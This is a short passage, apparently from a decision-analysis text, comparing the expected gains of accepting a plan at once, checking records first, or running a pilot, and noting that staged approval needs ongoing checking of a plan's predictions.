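| What the reviewer does | Expected gain after these costs |
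|---|---|
| Accepts the whole plan now | $20,000 |
| Checks the records, then decides | $38,000 |
| Runs a pilot, then decides | $31,000 |

Doing both would be a waste here. Good records raise the chance of success to 90%, so accepting the plan at once is worth $80,000. An equally accurate pilot would reduce that to $79,000 even if it were free, because it would stop some good plans. But if a failure would lose $500,000, a pilot after a good check would add $31,000, about twice what the pilot costs. The more a failure would cost, the stronger the case for staging a plan that has already passed a careful review.

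Staging also requires people to keep checking a plan after they approve it. A network that accepts one plan a week with six predictions each will soon have six predictions to check every week. If nobody has time to check them, plans that should end under the stopping rules will continue.
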